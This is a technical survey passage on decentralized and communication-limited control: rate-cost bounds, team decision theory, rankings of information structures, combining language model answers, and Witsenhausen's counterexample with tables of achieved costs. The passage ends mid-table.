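A controller must act without delay, so an engineer can't save bits by collecting many states and encoding them together. Tanaka and colleagues report that a practical code needs at most 1 bit more than the directed information, plus about 0.75 bits for each combination measured. For the target cost of 80, the minimum rate is therefore between 1.60 and 3.36 bits per step.

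Kostina and Hassibi analysed a simple code that sends only the "innovation", the difference between the true state and the controller's prediction. The sensor rounds this difference to a point on a grid and assigns shorter codewords to more common values. For a system with a growth factor of 2, the entropy of the rounded values was within about 0.7 bits of the lower bound, and the gap narrowed as the target cost approached its minimum.

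This code needs messages of varying length. If disturbances have no upper limit and every message has the same number of bits, a disturbance will eventually fall far outside the range of any fixed rounding rule, and the system will go out of control. Engineers can avoid this with a grid that widens when the error is large and narrows when it is small. Kostina and Hassibi left open whether such a scheme can approach their bound.

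Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, extended the theory to nonlinear systems. If F is the minimum directed information per step over n steps, the true minimum rate is between F and

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n bits.

The proof applies the strong functional representation lemma, used earlier to obtain short messages for single decisions, at each step. The upper limit is 5.8 bits for F = 1.5 and a long horizon, but it exceeds F by less than 9% at F = 100, so the result is most useful at high rates. The proof shows that a suitable code exists but doesn't provide a practical one.

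Calculating F is also difficult because the number of free parameters grows with the number of steps. A ten-step problem with just two states and two actions has 699,050. Atay and colleagues' *Single-Letterization of Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Static Time-Invariant Control (STIC) Systems* (2026) avoids this growth for systems in which the next state depends only on the latest action, such as a review site where the rating now displayed influences the next customers. Let X be the state, U the action and U′ the previous action. The long-run minimum is then the smallest value of I(X; U | U′) among policies that meet the cost limit and give U and U′ the same distribution. Finding it is a convex problem whose size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

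### Controllers with little memory

The Kalman filter in Tanaka and colleagues' design stores an estimate, with no penalty for this memory. In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, Fox and Tishby (2016) instead studied controllers that respond only to the latest observation. They looked for the linear rule that minimizes the information between that observation and the action for a given control cost.

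The best rule ignores some directions until the penalty on information is low enough. Suppose a single decision has two independent errors, with variances of 4 and 1, and the total loss is half the squared error left in each direction plus a penalty of 2 per nat of information. Measuring the first error is worthwhile until its variance has fallen to 2, which takes 0.5 bits. Measuring the second is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 1 per nat. In a system that continues over time, these thresholds also depend on the policy, because its actions change how widely the states vary.

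The separation principle can fail here. A controller without memory can't subtract the effects of its earlier actions, so those actions affect how uncertain it is about the present state. What it should observe and how it should act therefore depend on each other. Fox and Tishby derived equations that link the two, but the problem isn't convex, and the equations can have several solutions that are only locally optimal. Their companion paper, *Minimum-Information LQG Control - Part II* (2016), adds limited memory by treating reading from memory as another observation and writing to it as another action.

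### What a minimum rate implies about a model

The data-rate theorem requires a continuing supply of new information about the state, but the controller itself can be very simple. In the robot example with four messages, the controller can always keep the tilt between −1 and 1. The sensor reports which quarter of this range contains the tilt, and the controller looks up the corresponding push (1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5). It needs no memory, makes no predictions and contains no explicit description of how the robot moves.

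The engineer who wrote this table, however, had to know that the tilt doubles and that disturbances stay within 0.5. The derivations of the minimum rates also assume such knowledge. Atay and colleagues state this assumption and explain that treating the dynamics as known separates the question of how much communication is needed from the problem of learning.

Uncertainty about the dynamics can raise the number of bits needed. If the robot's growth factor could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, a tilt known to be between 0.5 and 1 could grow to anything from 0.95 to 2.1, a range 1.15 wide. The range would be 1 wide if the factor were exactly 2. Okano and Ishii's stability conditions therefore include the limits on the unknown parameters as well as the growth factors and the rate of lost messages.

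A controller may also have to learn about the channel. In *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that estimates how often messages are lost and then acts as if the estimate were exact. They calculated how accurate the estimate must be to keep the system stable, and how many observations of the channel are enough.

A controller can learn to stabilize a system without learning all of its dynamics. Standard methods first estimate the whole system, which takes a number of observations roughly proportional to the number of state variables. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) presents a method that learns only the directions in which errors grow. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) studies whether a similar reduction in observations is possible when the controller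 can't observe the full state.

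## Teams whose members know different things

In the balancing-robot example, a sensor reported the tilt but only the controller pushed the robot. Often, though, several people act, and each knows something the others don't. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such "teams" in the 1950s. The members of a team share a payoff, which depends on the state and on all their actions. They can agree on rules beforehand, but each must then act on their own observations. The information structure specifies which member observes what, and when.

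### Rules that no single member can improve

Suppose a machine runs only if two inspectors each replace a part. Each replacement costs 1, and a running machine earns 10. The team's payoffs are:

| | Second inspector replaces | Second inspector doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector replaces | 8 | −1 |
| First inspector doesn't | −1 | 0 |

If both inspectors plan to do nothing, neither can do better by acting alone, because replacing only one part loses 1. Team theorists call such rules "person-by-person optimal". Under the team-optimal rules, the best combination, both inspectors replace their parts and the team earns 8. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that person-by-person optimal rules can be arbitrarily worse than team-optimal ones. In this example, raising the machine's earnings from 10 to 1,000 would widen the gap but still give neither inspector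 a reason to act alone.

A search that improves one member's rule at a time can therefore get stuck. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since two members who each have ten possible observations and two actions have about a million pairs of rules between them. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

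### When linear rules are best

Radner found an important class of team problems that are easy to solve. His theorem appeared in 1962 in the published version of *Team Decision Problems*, which Radner and Marschak (1955) had circulated as a discussion paper. It applies when the loss is quadratic and strictly convex in the actions, and the state and observations have a joint normal distribution. Exactly one set of rules is then optimal for the team, and each member's action is a linear function of his or her observation, possibly plus a constant.

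Suppose two units can heat or cool a room that is s degrees below its target, where s has mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit has its own thermometer, which reads s with an independent error of variance 1. The units add u₁ and u₂ degrees, and the loss is (s − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

Suppose the second unit adds k times its reading. If the first unit reads y, the expected values of s and the other reading are both y/2, which leaves (1 − k)y/2 degrees to make up. The first unit should add half of that, or (1 − k)y/4, because its own action also adds to the loss. The two units' rules match when k = 1/5, with an expected loss of 0.6. If each unit instead added a quarter of its reading, as it would if working alone, the expected loss would be 0.625. If the units could pool their readings, they could lower it to 0.556.

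The proof that no other rules do better has two parts:

1. Suppose some other set of rules had a lower loss. Since the loss is convex, moving every member's rule slightly towards that set would already lower it. For a smooth loss, the effect of a small joint change is the sum of the effects of changing each member's rule alone. At least one member could therefore have lowered the loss alone. So if no member can improve matters alone, the rules are team-optimal.
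2. With bell curves, the expected value of one variable given another is linear. The best reply to linear rules is therefore also linear, and solving a set of linear equations gives rules that no member can improve.

*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) describes how Krainak and colleagues extended the first part to other smooth, convex losses. Smoothness matters because members can otherwise be stuck with a poor choice that neither can improve alone. Suppose the payoff is the smaller of two members' efforts, each between 0 and 1. If both make zero effort, neither can raise the payoff alone, though full effort from both is best. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) uses an example to show how linear programming can find the best rules for payoffs with corners, like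 this one.

Radner's theorem assumes that no member's action affects what another observes. Suppose instead that the second unit reads its thermometer after the first has acted, so its reading is s − u₁ plus an error. If it also knows the first unit's reading, it can work out u₁ and add it back to recover the reading it would otherwise have had. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, studied "partially nested" information structures, in which any member whose observation is affected by an earlier member's action also knows what that earlier member knew. For linear systems with bell-curve noise and quadratic losses, removing the effect of earlier actions in the same way turns the problem into one that Radner's theorem covers, so linear rules are again best.

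If the second unit doesn't know the first one's reading, the information structure is nonclassical. A low reading at the second unit could mean that the room was already warm or that the first unit heated it strongly. The first unit then has to consider both how its action will affect the temperature and what it will reveal to the second. The best rules may no longer be linear, as Witsenhausen's counterexample shows.

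A single person who forgets can have the same difficulty. Yüksel and Saldi use a model by Witsenhausen in which a different team member takes each action. In this model, a person who remembers everything is represented as a team whose later members know all that the earlier ones knew. A controller without memory, like those that Fox and Tishby studied, is represented as a team with a nonclassical information structure.

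### Why each member's experiment is not enough

Suppose two inspectors each run the balanced test, which is right 80% of the time, on one machine that is faulty with probability 1/2. They may make the same errors, perhaps because they test the same contaminated oil sample, or their errors may be independent. In one team problem, the team earns 1 only if both inspectors guess the machine's condition correctly. In another, a faulty machine counts as +1 and a sound one as −1, each inspector reports a number, and the loss is the squared error of the average of the two numbers.

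| | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both guess right | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.64 | 0.47 |

If the inspectors always make the same errors, both are right whenever either is, but their average is no better than one inspector's estimate. That estimate is +0.6 or −0.6, and its expected squared error is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, but averaging cancels some of the errors. When each reports +k or −k, the expected squared error of the average is 1 − 1.2k + 0.68k², which is lowest at about k = 0.88. Each inspector should therefore report a more extreme number than their own best estimate of +0.6 or −0.6.

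Each inspector has the same experiment in both columns, so applying Blackwell's theorem to each inspector separately can only rank the columns as equal. But shared errors are better in one problem and independent errors in the other.

More similar signals don't always help people coordinate. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) discusses an example by Awaya and Krishna in which two people each receive a signal in each of two periods, then decide separately whether to invest. A favourable signal proves that the state is good, but an unfavourable one can occur in either state. Suppose signals are favourable 80% of the time in the good state. If the two people's signals are independent, someone who saw exactly one favourable signal can be 96% sure that the other person saw at least one. If their signals in each period have a correlation of 0.3, that probability falls to 94%, because her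 unfavourable signal makes it more likely that the other person's signal in that period was also unfavourable.

In a team, a member who keeps only their posterior about the state may also lose information the team needs. Suppose a fault has probability 1/2, and a tester's wires are reversed with probability 1/2, which makes it show the opposite of the true result. One inspector sees the display, and another knows whether the wires are reversed. A repair starts if exactly one of them presses a button. Neither inspector's observation alone changes the probability of a fault. But if the first presses when the display is positive and the second presses when the wires are reversed, the repair starts exactly when the true result is positive. In general, each member must keep whatever affects the joint probabilities of the state and the other members' observations.

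### Ranking the information of a whole team

Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, repaired the ordering for two members by comparing their joint observations. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, extended it to any finite number of members and, under a technical condition, to continuous observations. Information structure A is worth at least as much as B in every team problem exactly when the members can imitate B in the following way:

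B(y₁, …, yₙ | s) = Σ_z P(z) Σₓ A(x₁, …, xₙ | s) M₁(y₁ | x₁, z) ⋯ Mₙ(yₙ | xₙ, z).

Here xᵢ is what member i observes under A, and yᵢ imitates what that member would observe under B. Each member garbles their own observation without using anyone else's. The garblings may all use the same random number z, such as the result of a coin toss that everyone sees, provided z is independent of the state and the observations.

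Neither of the 80% structures is a joint garbling of the other. To imitate the other structure, each inspector's result must still be right 80% of the time, so the inspectors can't add noise. Without noise, they can't make shared errors independent or independent errors coincide. One person who held both independent results could imitate shared errors by copying the first result twice, but two inspectors who can't talk to each other cannot do this.

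If the inspectors share one result that is right 80% of the time, however, they can imitate two independent tests that are each right two-thirds of the time by rolling a nine-sided die that both can see. On a roll of 1 to 5, both report the result as it is. On 6 or 7, only the first inspector reverses it, and on 8 or 9, only the second does. Both are then right with probability 5/9 × 0.8 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 5/9 × 0.2 = 1/9, just as with independent tests. If they rolled private dice, their errors would still tend to coincide.

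Sharing a die doesn't raise a team's best possible payoff, because the members could agree beforehand to act as if the best number had come up. Choosing at random doesn't help one person for the same reason. But allowing shared randomness makes the set of possible imitations convex, so Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel can prove the converse by the same separating argument as for one person. They also extend Le Cam's deficiency to teams, replacing ordinary garblings with joint ones.

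### When others have different aims

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff, even if her opponent knows she has it and plays differently. She can ignore the information, so she keeps her old strategies and gains new ones, while her opponent's strategies stay the same. The highest payoff she can guarantee whatever her opponent does therefore can't fall. By the minimax theorem, this guaranteed payoff equals her equilibrium payoff.

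Pęski found the exact ranking of information structures for finite zero-sum games. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) extended it to continuous observations. The maximizer wants a high payoff, and her opponent, the minimizer, wants a low one. Structure A is at least as good as B for the maximizer in every zero-sum game exactly when some garbling of the maximizer's observations in A produces the same structure as some garbling of the minimizer's observations in B. The condition is sufficient because garbling the maximizer's observations can't help her and garbling the minimizer's can't hurt her. She therefore does at least as well with A as with the common structure, and at least as well with the common structure as with B.

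Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's 2022 paper covers zero-sum games between two teams, in which teammates can benefit from sharing a coin toss. Suppose a burglar chooses one of two doors, and two guards can stop him only if both stand at that door. If the guards both follow one coin toss that he can't see, they stop him half the time. If they toss separate coins, they stop him only a quarter of the time, and if they follow a fixed plan that he knows, they never stop him.

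In games where interests partly coincide, information can hurt everyone. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's 2020 paper describes a card game by Bassan and colleagues in which the first player guesses whether a card is red or black, and the second hears this guess before making her own. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the other colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and get only $2. Both would prefer that they ignore the information, but neither can trust the other to do so. If the first player names the wrong colour, the second can name the right one and take the $6. This can't happen in a team, because nobody gains by breaking an agreement that is best for the team.

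### Pooling the answers of language models

Zhang and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to compare ways of combining answers from several language models. The system gives only one answer, so the models don't act separately. The result of a vote or a debate is a garbling of the models' private information, so someone who had all that information could do at least as well.

In practice nobody can collect everything the models learned in training, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability each model gives to each answer. For each answer, they multiply the models' probabilities together, then rescale the products to add up to 1. This gives the exact posterior if the answers have equal prior probabilities and the models' information is independent given the true answer.

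Suppose three models are choosing between answers A and B. Two give A a probability of 0.55, and the third gives B a probability of 0.95. A majority vote picks A, but multiplying the three probabilities for each answer and normalizing gives B a probability of 0.93. If the models make the same errors, though, multiplying counts the same evidence more than once.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answering every question five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

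| Task | Best single model | Majority vote | Best debate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 80.2 | 84.9 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Formal logic | 58.7 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Sentence completion | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Common sense | 83.0 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| Alignment labelling | 55.7 | 56.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| Medical entrance exam | 57.7 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.7 |

The product did best on every task, but on three of the six it led the next-best method by less than half a point, while results typically varied by up to about a point between runs. It also relied on a small network that corrected each model's probabilities. Without that network, multiplying them brought only marginal gains. Debate could still be useful despite the theorem, which assumes ideal reasoners, because a real model might notice a mistake in its own reasoning when another model challenges it.

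### A coordinator who sees what everyone knows

When a team acts repeatedly, each member's history grows, and the members would like to replace it with an information state. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) find one by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the members share. The coordinator gives each member a "prescription", a rule that turns the member's private information into an action.

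In the simplest example, two team members each choose between two actions. Both see the same yes-or-no observation, and each also sees a private one. A member has four possible combinations of observations and so 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules to compare. The coordinator can find the same best plan by treating the two values of the shared observation separately. With that value fixed, each member has four rules for using the private observation, so there are 16 pairs to compare for each value and 32 in all.

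Over several steps, the coordinator is a single decision-maker with a perfect memory, so the usual theory applies. The coordinator's belief gives the joint probabilities of the state and of every member's private information, given what everyone knows. It is an information state, and the dynamic-programming equation becomes

Vₙ(b) = max over (g₁, …, gₘ) of E[ u + Vₙ₋₁(b′) ],

where gᵢ is member i's prescription, u is the immediate payoff and b′ is the next belief. Nobody has to play the coordinator. All the members can calculate the belief and the prescriptions for themselves, because they have the same shared information and agreed on the plan in advance.

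Mahajan and Mannan illustrate the method with two devices that send packets over one channel. Each can store one packet and knows only whether its own store is full, but both see who sent what in the past. If both send at once, neither packet gets through. In a simplified version where the channel is otherwise always free, the chance that a packet gets through now is:

| Probability that each device has a packet | Both send if they have one | Only the first may send |
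|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The prescriptions also determine what the devices learn. If both were allowed to send and neither did, they learn that both stores were empty. If only the first was allowed to send, they learn nothing about the second device's store from silence. After a collision, both know that both stores are full, so one device should wait.

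Nayyar and colleagues explain that the coordinator's belief is an adequate summary of the shared history only if all the members agree to use it. If the second member's actions depend on the whole shared history, the first may need that history to predict them. When all the members use the belief, each acts on it and on his or her private information.

The coordinator must choose a rule for each member that assigns an action to every possible private observation, instead of choosing the actions directly. Mahajan and Mannan explain that a team-optimal plan based on a shared information state requires such rules, because members who chose actions from that state alone would ignore their private information. A member with two actions and ten possible private observations has 1,024 possible rules, and one with 20 observations has more than a million. The method therefore works best when members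 share most of what they know. If they share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing and must fix every rule in advance.

Sometimes the members can first shorten their private information. In the packet example, packets arrive at the two devices independently, so a device can discard its record of what its store held in the past, whatever rule the other device follows. Its private information is then a single bit.

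Researchers have been wrong about which summaries are enough. Witsenhausen proposed a form for the best rules when members share their information after a delay, but Varaiya and Walrand found a two-member example in which rules of that form are suboptimal. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) revisits that example and proposes a method that chooses actions instead of rules. The method would greatly reduce the computation, but it is hard to reconcile with Mahajan and Mannan's argument.

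*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) extends the coordinator's belief to contests between teams. In one example, a defender knows which of two sites is vulnerable, and her teammate can protect one of them. The teammate can learn which site is vulnerable only from her actions, but the attacker sees them too, so the defender must balance helping her teammate against informing the attacker.

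## Witsenhausen's counterexample: when actions also carry messages

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a team problem with a nonclassical information structure and only two actions. For many settings, including the standard benchmark, researchers still don't know the best rules.

### Two units and one room

Suppose a room starts x₀ degrees away from its target temperature, where x₀ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two units heat or cool it in turn:

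1. The first unit reads x₀ exactly and adds u₁ degrees, which leaves the room at x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
2. The second unit reads y = x₁ + v, where the thermometer error v follows a bell curve with variance 1. It doesn't know x₀ or u₁. It removes u₂ degrees, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

The team wants to minimize

E[k²u₁² + x₂²].

The first unit therefore measures the temperature exactly, but any change it makes adds to the cost. The second unit's changes add nothing to the cost, but its thermometer is poor. If the second unit also had access to x₀, the cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could remove x₀.

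For any fixed rule for the first unit, the second unit should remove the expected value of x₁ given its reading. But the team can't work backward as in dynamic programming, finding the second unit's rule before the first's. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, attribute this to the second unit's lack of access to the first unit's observation.

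Linear rules are best for a single controller with a perfect memory in linear problems with bell-curve noise and a quadratic cost. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) describes the natural conjecture that they would also be best for several controllers. In Witsenhausen's problem, the best reply to a linear rule is also linear, so neither controller can improve on the best linear pair by changing only its own rule.

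The usual benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first unit does nothing, the second unit's expected squared error is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first removes the whole deviation, the control cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the lowest cost with linear rules is 1 − k² = 0.96. The first unit can attain it by removing either about 4% or about 96% of the deviation. Some older tables give 0.9619, which can't be the minimum because doing nothing gives 0.9615.

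### Making the temperature readable

Witsenhausen's alternative was for the first unit to move the room to +5 degrees if it starts above the target and to −5 if it starts below. The second unit then only has to tell +5 from −5, which it almost always can, since a mistake requires a thermometer error of more than 5 standard deviations. The average squared move is

E[(|x₀| − 5)²] = 25 − 10 × 3.989 + 25 = 10.1,

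where 3.989 is the average size of x₀. The first unit pays 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.404, and the second unit's errors add only 0.00002. This is less than half the cost of the best linear rules.

The first unit encodes a message in the temperature itself, which control theorists call "signalling". Zhu and Başar give a short proof that this works, using levels of +4 and −4. The first unit's penalty is less than 0.3634, and a simple bound on the bell curve shows that misreadings add less than 0.0108.

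More levels allow smaller moves, but levels too close together are hard to tell apart. If the levels are d degrees apart and starting temperatures are spread roughly evenly between them, the average squared move is d²/12. With d = 6.5, the first unit's penalty is about 0.14, and the thermometer error exceeds half the gap about once in 870 readings.

Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, and Mehmetoglu and colleagues list the costs that successive researchers achieved:

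| Rule for the first unit | Levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen, 1968 | 2 | 0.4043 |
| Bansal and Başar, 1987 | 2 | 0.3650 |
| Deng and Ho, 1999 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli, 2001 | 5, sloped | 0.1701 |
| Lee, Lau and Ho, 2001 | 7, sloped | 0.16731 |
| Li, Marden and Shamma, 2009 | 7, sloped | 0.16708 |
| Kron and colleagues, 2012 | 8, sloped | 0.166925 |
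| Mehmetoglu and colleagues, 2014 | 10, sloped | 0.166923 |

Since 2001, these improvements have lowered the cost by only about 0.0004. None of the rules is proved optimal.

On a sloped level, the first unit stops slightly short of the central value. If the second unit can tell which level the room is on and removes that level's central value, the first should leave k²/(1 + k²) of the distance, or about 4%. Completing the move would add more to the penalty for movement than it would take off the penalty for the small remaining error. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2016) found in *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* that the levels are also very slightly curved. This agrees with a theorem by Wu and Verdú that no rule made of straight pieces is exactly optimal.

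The same paper also covers the case where the first unit can send a separate message over a noisy channel. With a signal power nine times that of the noise, the cost under nonlinear rules fell from 0.167 to 0.012. The best linear rules gave a cost of 0.203, so nonlinear rules were much better even with a direct channel.

### How researchers searched for better rules

Kron and colleagues alternated between the two units. They found the best x₁ for each starting temperature given the second unit's rule, then calculated the expected x₁ for each reading given the first unit's rule. Such a search can get stuck, and it would not improve on the best linear pair if it started there. They therefore began with k = 3, where the first unit should hardly act, and gradually lowered k to 0.2. Steps appeared when k was between 0.6 and 0.4.

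Mehmetoglu and colleagues instead let the first unit choose among several straight pieces at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−cost/T). As they lowered T, the choices became less random and a single piece split into more and more steps. The formula resembles the optimal rule for trading payoff against information, and the 2014 paper notes that the method could equally penalize mutual information.

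Telsang and colleagues derived two linked equations that any optimal pair of rules must satisfy. For the benchmark, both of the best linear rules, with their matching replies, solve the equations, and so must the optimal nonlinear pair. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the equations have only one solution, and it means that solving them is not enough to find the best rules.

The difference can be large. In the group's earlier paper, *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020) solved the equations numerically for k = 0.001 and σ = 1,000, and obtained a rule with four levels and a cost of 0.1137. If the first unit instead moved the room's temperature to the nearest multiple of 12 degrees, its cost would be about 0.000012, and misreadings would add almost nothing.

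### How much worse linear rules can be

In 1999 Mitter and Sahai showed that the best linear cost can exceed the cost of a stepped rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose k shrinks and σ grows so that kσ stays at 1. The best linear cost is then 1 − k², which approaches 1. But a stepped rule can keep its levels a fixed distance apart, so its cost of moving shrinks in proportion to k². With k = 0.01, σ = 100 and levels 10 degrees apart, the total cost is about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the linear cost. The rule needs more than two levels, because the best two-level rule still has a cost of about 0.36.

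To tell how close a stepped rule is to the optimum, we need a lower bound on the cost of every possible rule, which these comparisons don't provide. Giving the second unit more information yields a lower bound, but giving it x₀ lowers the cost to zero, so that bound is useless. Grover, Park and Sahai found better lower bounds in 2013 and combined them with explicit strategies. The cost of these strategies is at most a constant multiple of the minimum, and the constant is the same for every k and σ.

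A finer search could in principle get as close as we like to the minimum cost in Witsenhausen's problem. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that rules with finitely many values are enough for this. But finding the best such rule may be slow. In 1986 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, though their theorem concerns the whole family of discrete problems and doesn't rule out a quick solution when the random quantities follow bell curves.

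In 2011 Wu and Verdú simplified the problem by treating the distribution of x₁ as the thing to choose. If P is the distribution of x₀ and Q that of x₁, the minimum cost is

min over Q of k² W²(P, Q) + mmse(Q).

Here W²(P, Q) is the smallest average squared move that turns P into Q, and mmse(Q) is the average squared error of the second unit's best estimate of x₁. Along a line, the average squared move is smallest when points keep their order, so a warmer start should never lead to a cooler x₁. The first term is smallest when the distribution is left unchanged, and the second is small when the distribution is gathered at a few well-separated points.

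### The exact boundary

Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are optimal if the cost contains no product of the two units' decisions, as when the second unit has to estimate the original x₀ instead of removing what is left. For Witsenhausen's own cost, whether they are optimal depends on k and σ. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal.

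If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every k above zero. For any larger σ, they are optimal exactly when k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. Some values are:

| Initial spread σ | Smallest k for which linear rules are optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| Very large | Approaches 2 |

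At or above the boundary, there is essentially one optimal pair of rules. The first unit leaves a share α of the deviation, where α solves

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

Below the boundary, every optimal rule for the first unit is nonlinear.

To prove this, Lu and Li ask whether a nonlinear change for extreme temperatures alone could improve a linear rule. Suppose the first unit sends every deviation above some huge T to the single temperature cT, where c is slightly above 1, and the second treats any reading near cT as exactly cT. The change lowers the cost if it meets two conditions:

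- It must be cheaper for the extreme temperatures. A deviation of T used to cost about k²(1 − α)T² in total and now costs about k²(c − 1)²T², so c must be below 1 + √(1 − α).
- Other starting temperatures must hardly ever produce readings near cT, because the second unit would misread them. Ordinary readings have variance 1 + α²σ². For them to be much rarer near cT than deviations above T are, c must be above √(α² + 1/σ²).

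With k = 1 and σ = 1, the best linear rule has α = 0.68, so any c between 1.21 and 1.56 works and the linear rule isn't optimal. With k = 2 and σ = 1, α is 0.93. Then c would have to be both below 1.26 and above 1.37, so this change can't help.

Lu and Li also used Wu and Verdú's form of the problem to show that no other change can help in such cases. Suppose x₁ has a different distribution from the one the linear rule gives it. If the second unit kept its linear rule, the cost would rise by a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two distributions. The second unit can offset some of this rise by adapting its rule, but the thermometer error blurs the differences between the distributions, which limits the gain to another multiple of the same squared distance. The linear rule is optimal if the first multiple is at least as large as the second. This condition on α is the same as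 having no suitable c, so the two arguments together give the exact boundary.

As a check, Lu and Li searched for better nonlinear rules at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found improvements at 39 of the 106 combinations below the boundary and at none of the 86 above it. The 67 failures below the boundary don't contradict the theorem, because a finite search can miss gains that come only from very rare temperatures.

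This may explain an error in earlier work. Telsang and colleagues' 2020 paper said linear rules were known to be optimal for k = 1 with both σ = 5 and σ = 1. Lu and Li's boundaries for k are 1.98 and 1.57, so linear rules are not optimal in either case. The 2020 paper relied on Wu and Verdú's result that nonlinear rules are better when k is below about 0.56 and σ is large, but that result doesn't show that linear rules are best for higher k. In 2016, Mehmetoglu and colleagues had already found a stepped rule for k = 0.63 and σ = 5 with a cost of 0.844, compared with 0.961 for the best linear rule. For k = 1 and σ = 1, Telsang and colleagues' numerical solution had the same cost as the linear rules to six decimal places. A better rule that differed from the linear ones only at extremely rare temperatures would look the same in such a test.

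### Why the best rule has no simple formula

Below the boundary, Lu and Li also proved that no optimal rule for the first unit is "tame". Tame functions include every function defined by finitely many pieces, each built from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. If x₁ were a tame function of x₀, the ratio x₁/x₀ would approach a single value as x₀ grew, because the ratio is bounded. But under an optimal rule, the ratio keeps moving between two different values however large x₀ becomes. A staircase with ever-wider steps would behave this way.

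Each rule in the table of costs has finitely many simple pieces, so by the theorem none of them can be exactly optimal. The theorem doesn't rule out formulas that oscillate forever, such as some involving sines. It also gives no lower bound on the extra cost of a simple rule. At the benchmark, a starting temperature beyond 20 degrees has a probability of only about 0.00006, so the shape of the rule there has little effect on the average cost.

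### Passing a signal along

Zhu and Başar studied longer chains in which each unit after the first has only a noisy reading of the temperature the previous one left. The middle units must both interpret a signal and send one. Zhu and Başar restricted all units except the last to linear rules.

Every temperature then follows a bell curve with mean zero, so its variance describes the whole distribution. If a middle unit removes a share a of its reading, the variance changes from P to

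(1 − a)²P + a²R,

where R is the variance of its thermometer error. The team can therefore find the best linear rules by dynamic programming with a single number, the variance.

This doesn't make the solution simple. With three units, a starting variance of 25, thermometer errors of variance 1 and k = 0.2 for each of the first two units, a numerical search found three locally best plans:

| Plan | Share the first unit removes | Share of its reading the second removes | Cost |
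|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 49% | 75% | 0.901 |
| Cancel | 95% | 5% | 0.958 |
| Defer | 5% | 5% | 0.958 |

Sharing the work is best here only for starting variances between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range the first unit should do nearly everything, and above it the last unit should. Zhu and Başar also proved that as the starting variance grows without limit, the best linear cost approaches the cost of leaving everything to the last unit.

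Stepped rules are far better in this example too. If the first unit uses one of the ten-level rules from the two-unit problem and the second does nothing, the third faces the same problem that the second faced in the two-unit case, and the cost is 0.167.

### What a reading means

In Blackwell's theorem, a fixed table gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here the first unit's rule helps to determine that table, so the second unit can't interpret a reading without knowing the rule. Suppose its thermometer reads 3 degrees in the benchmark problem:

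| First unit's rule | Degrees the second unit should remove |
|---|---|
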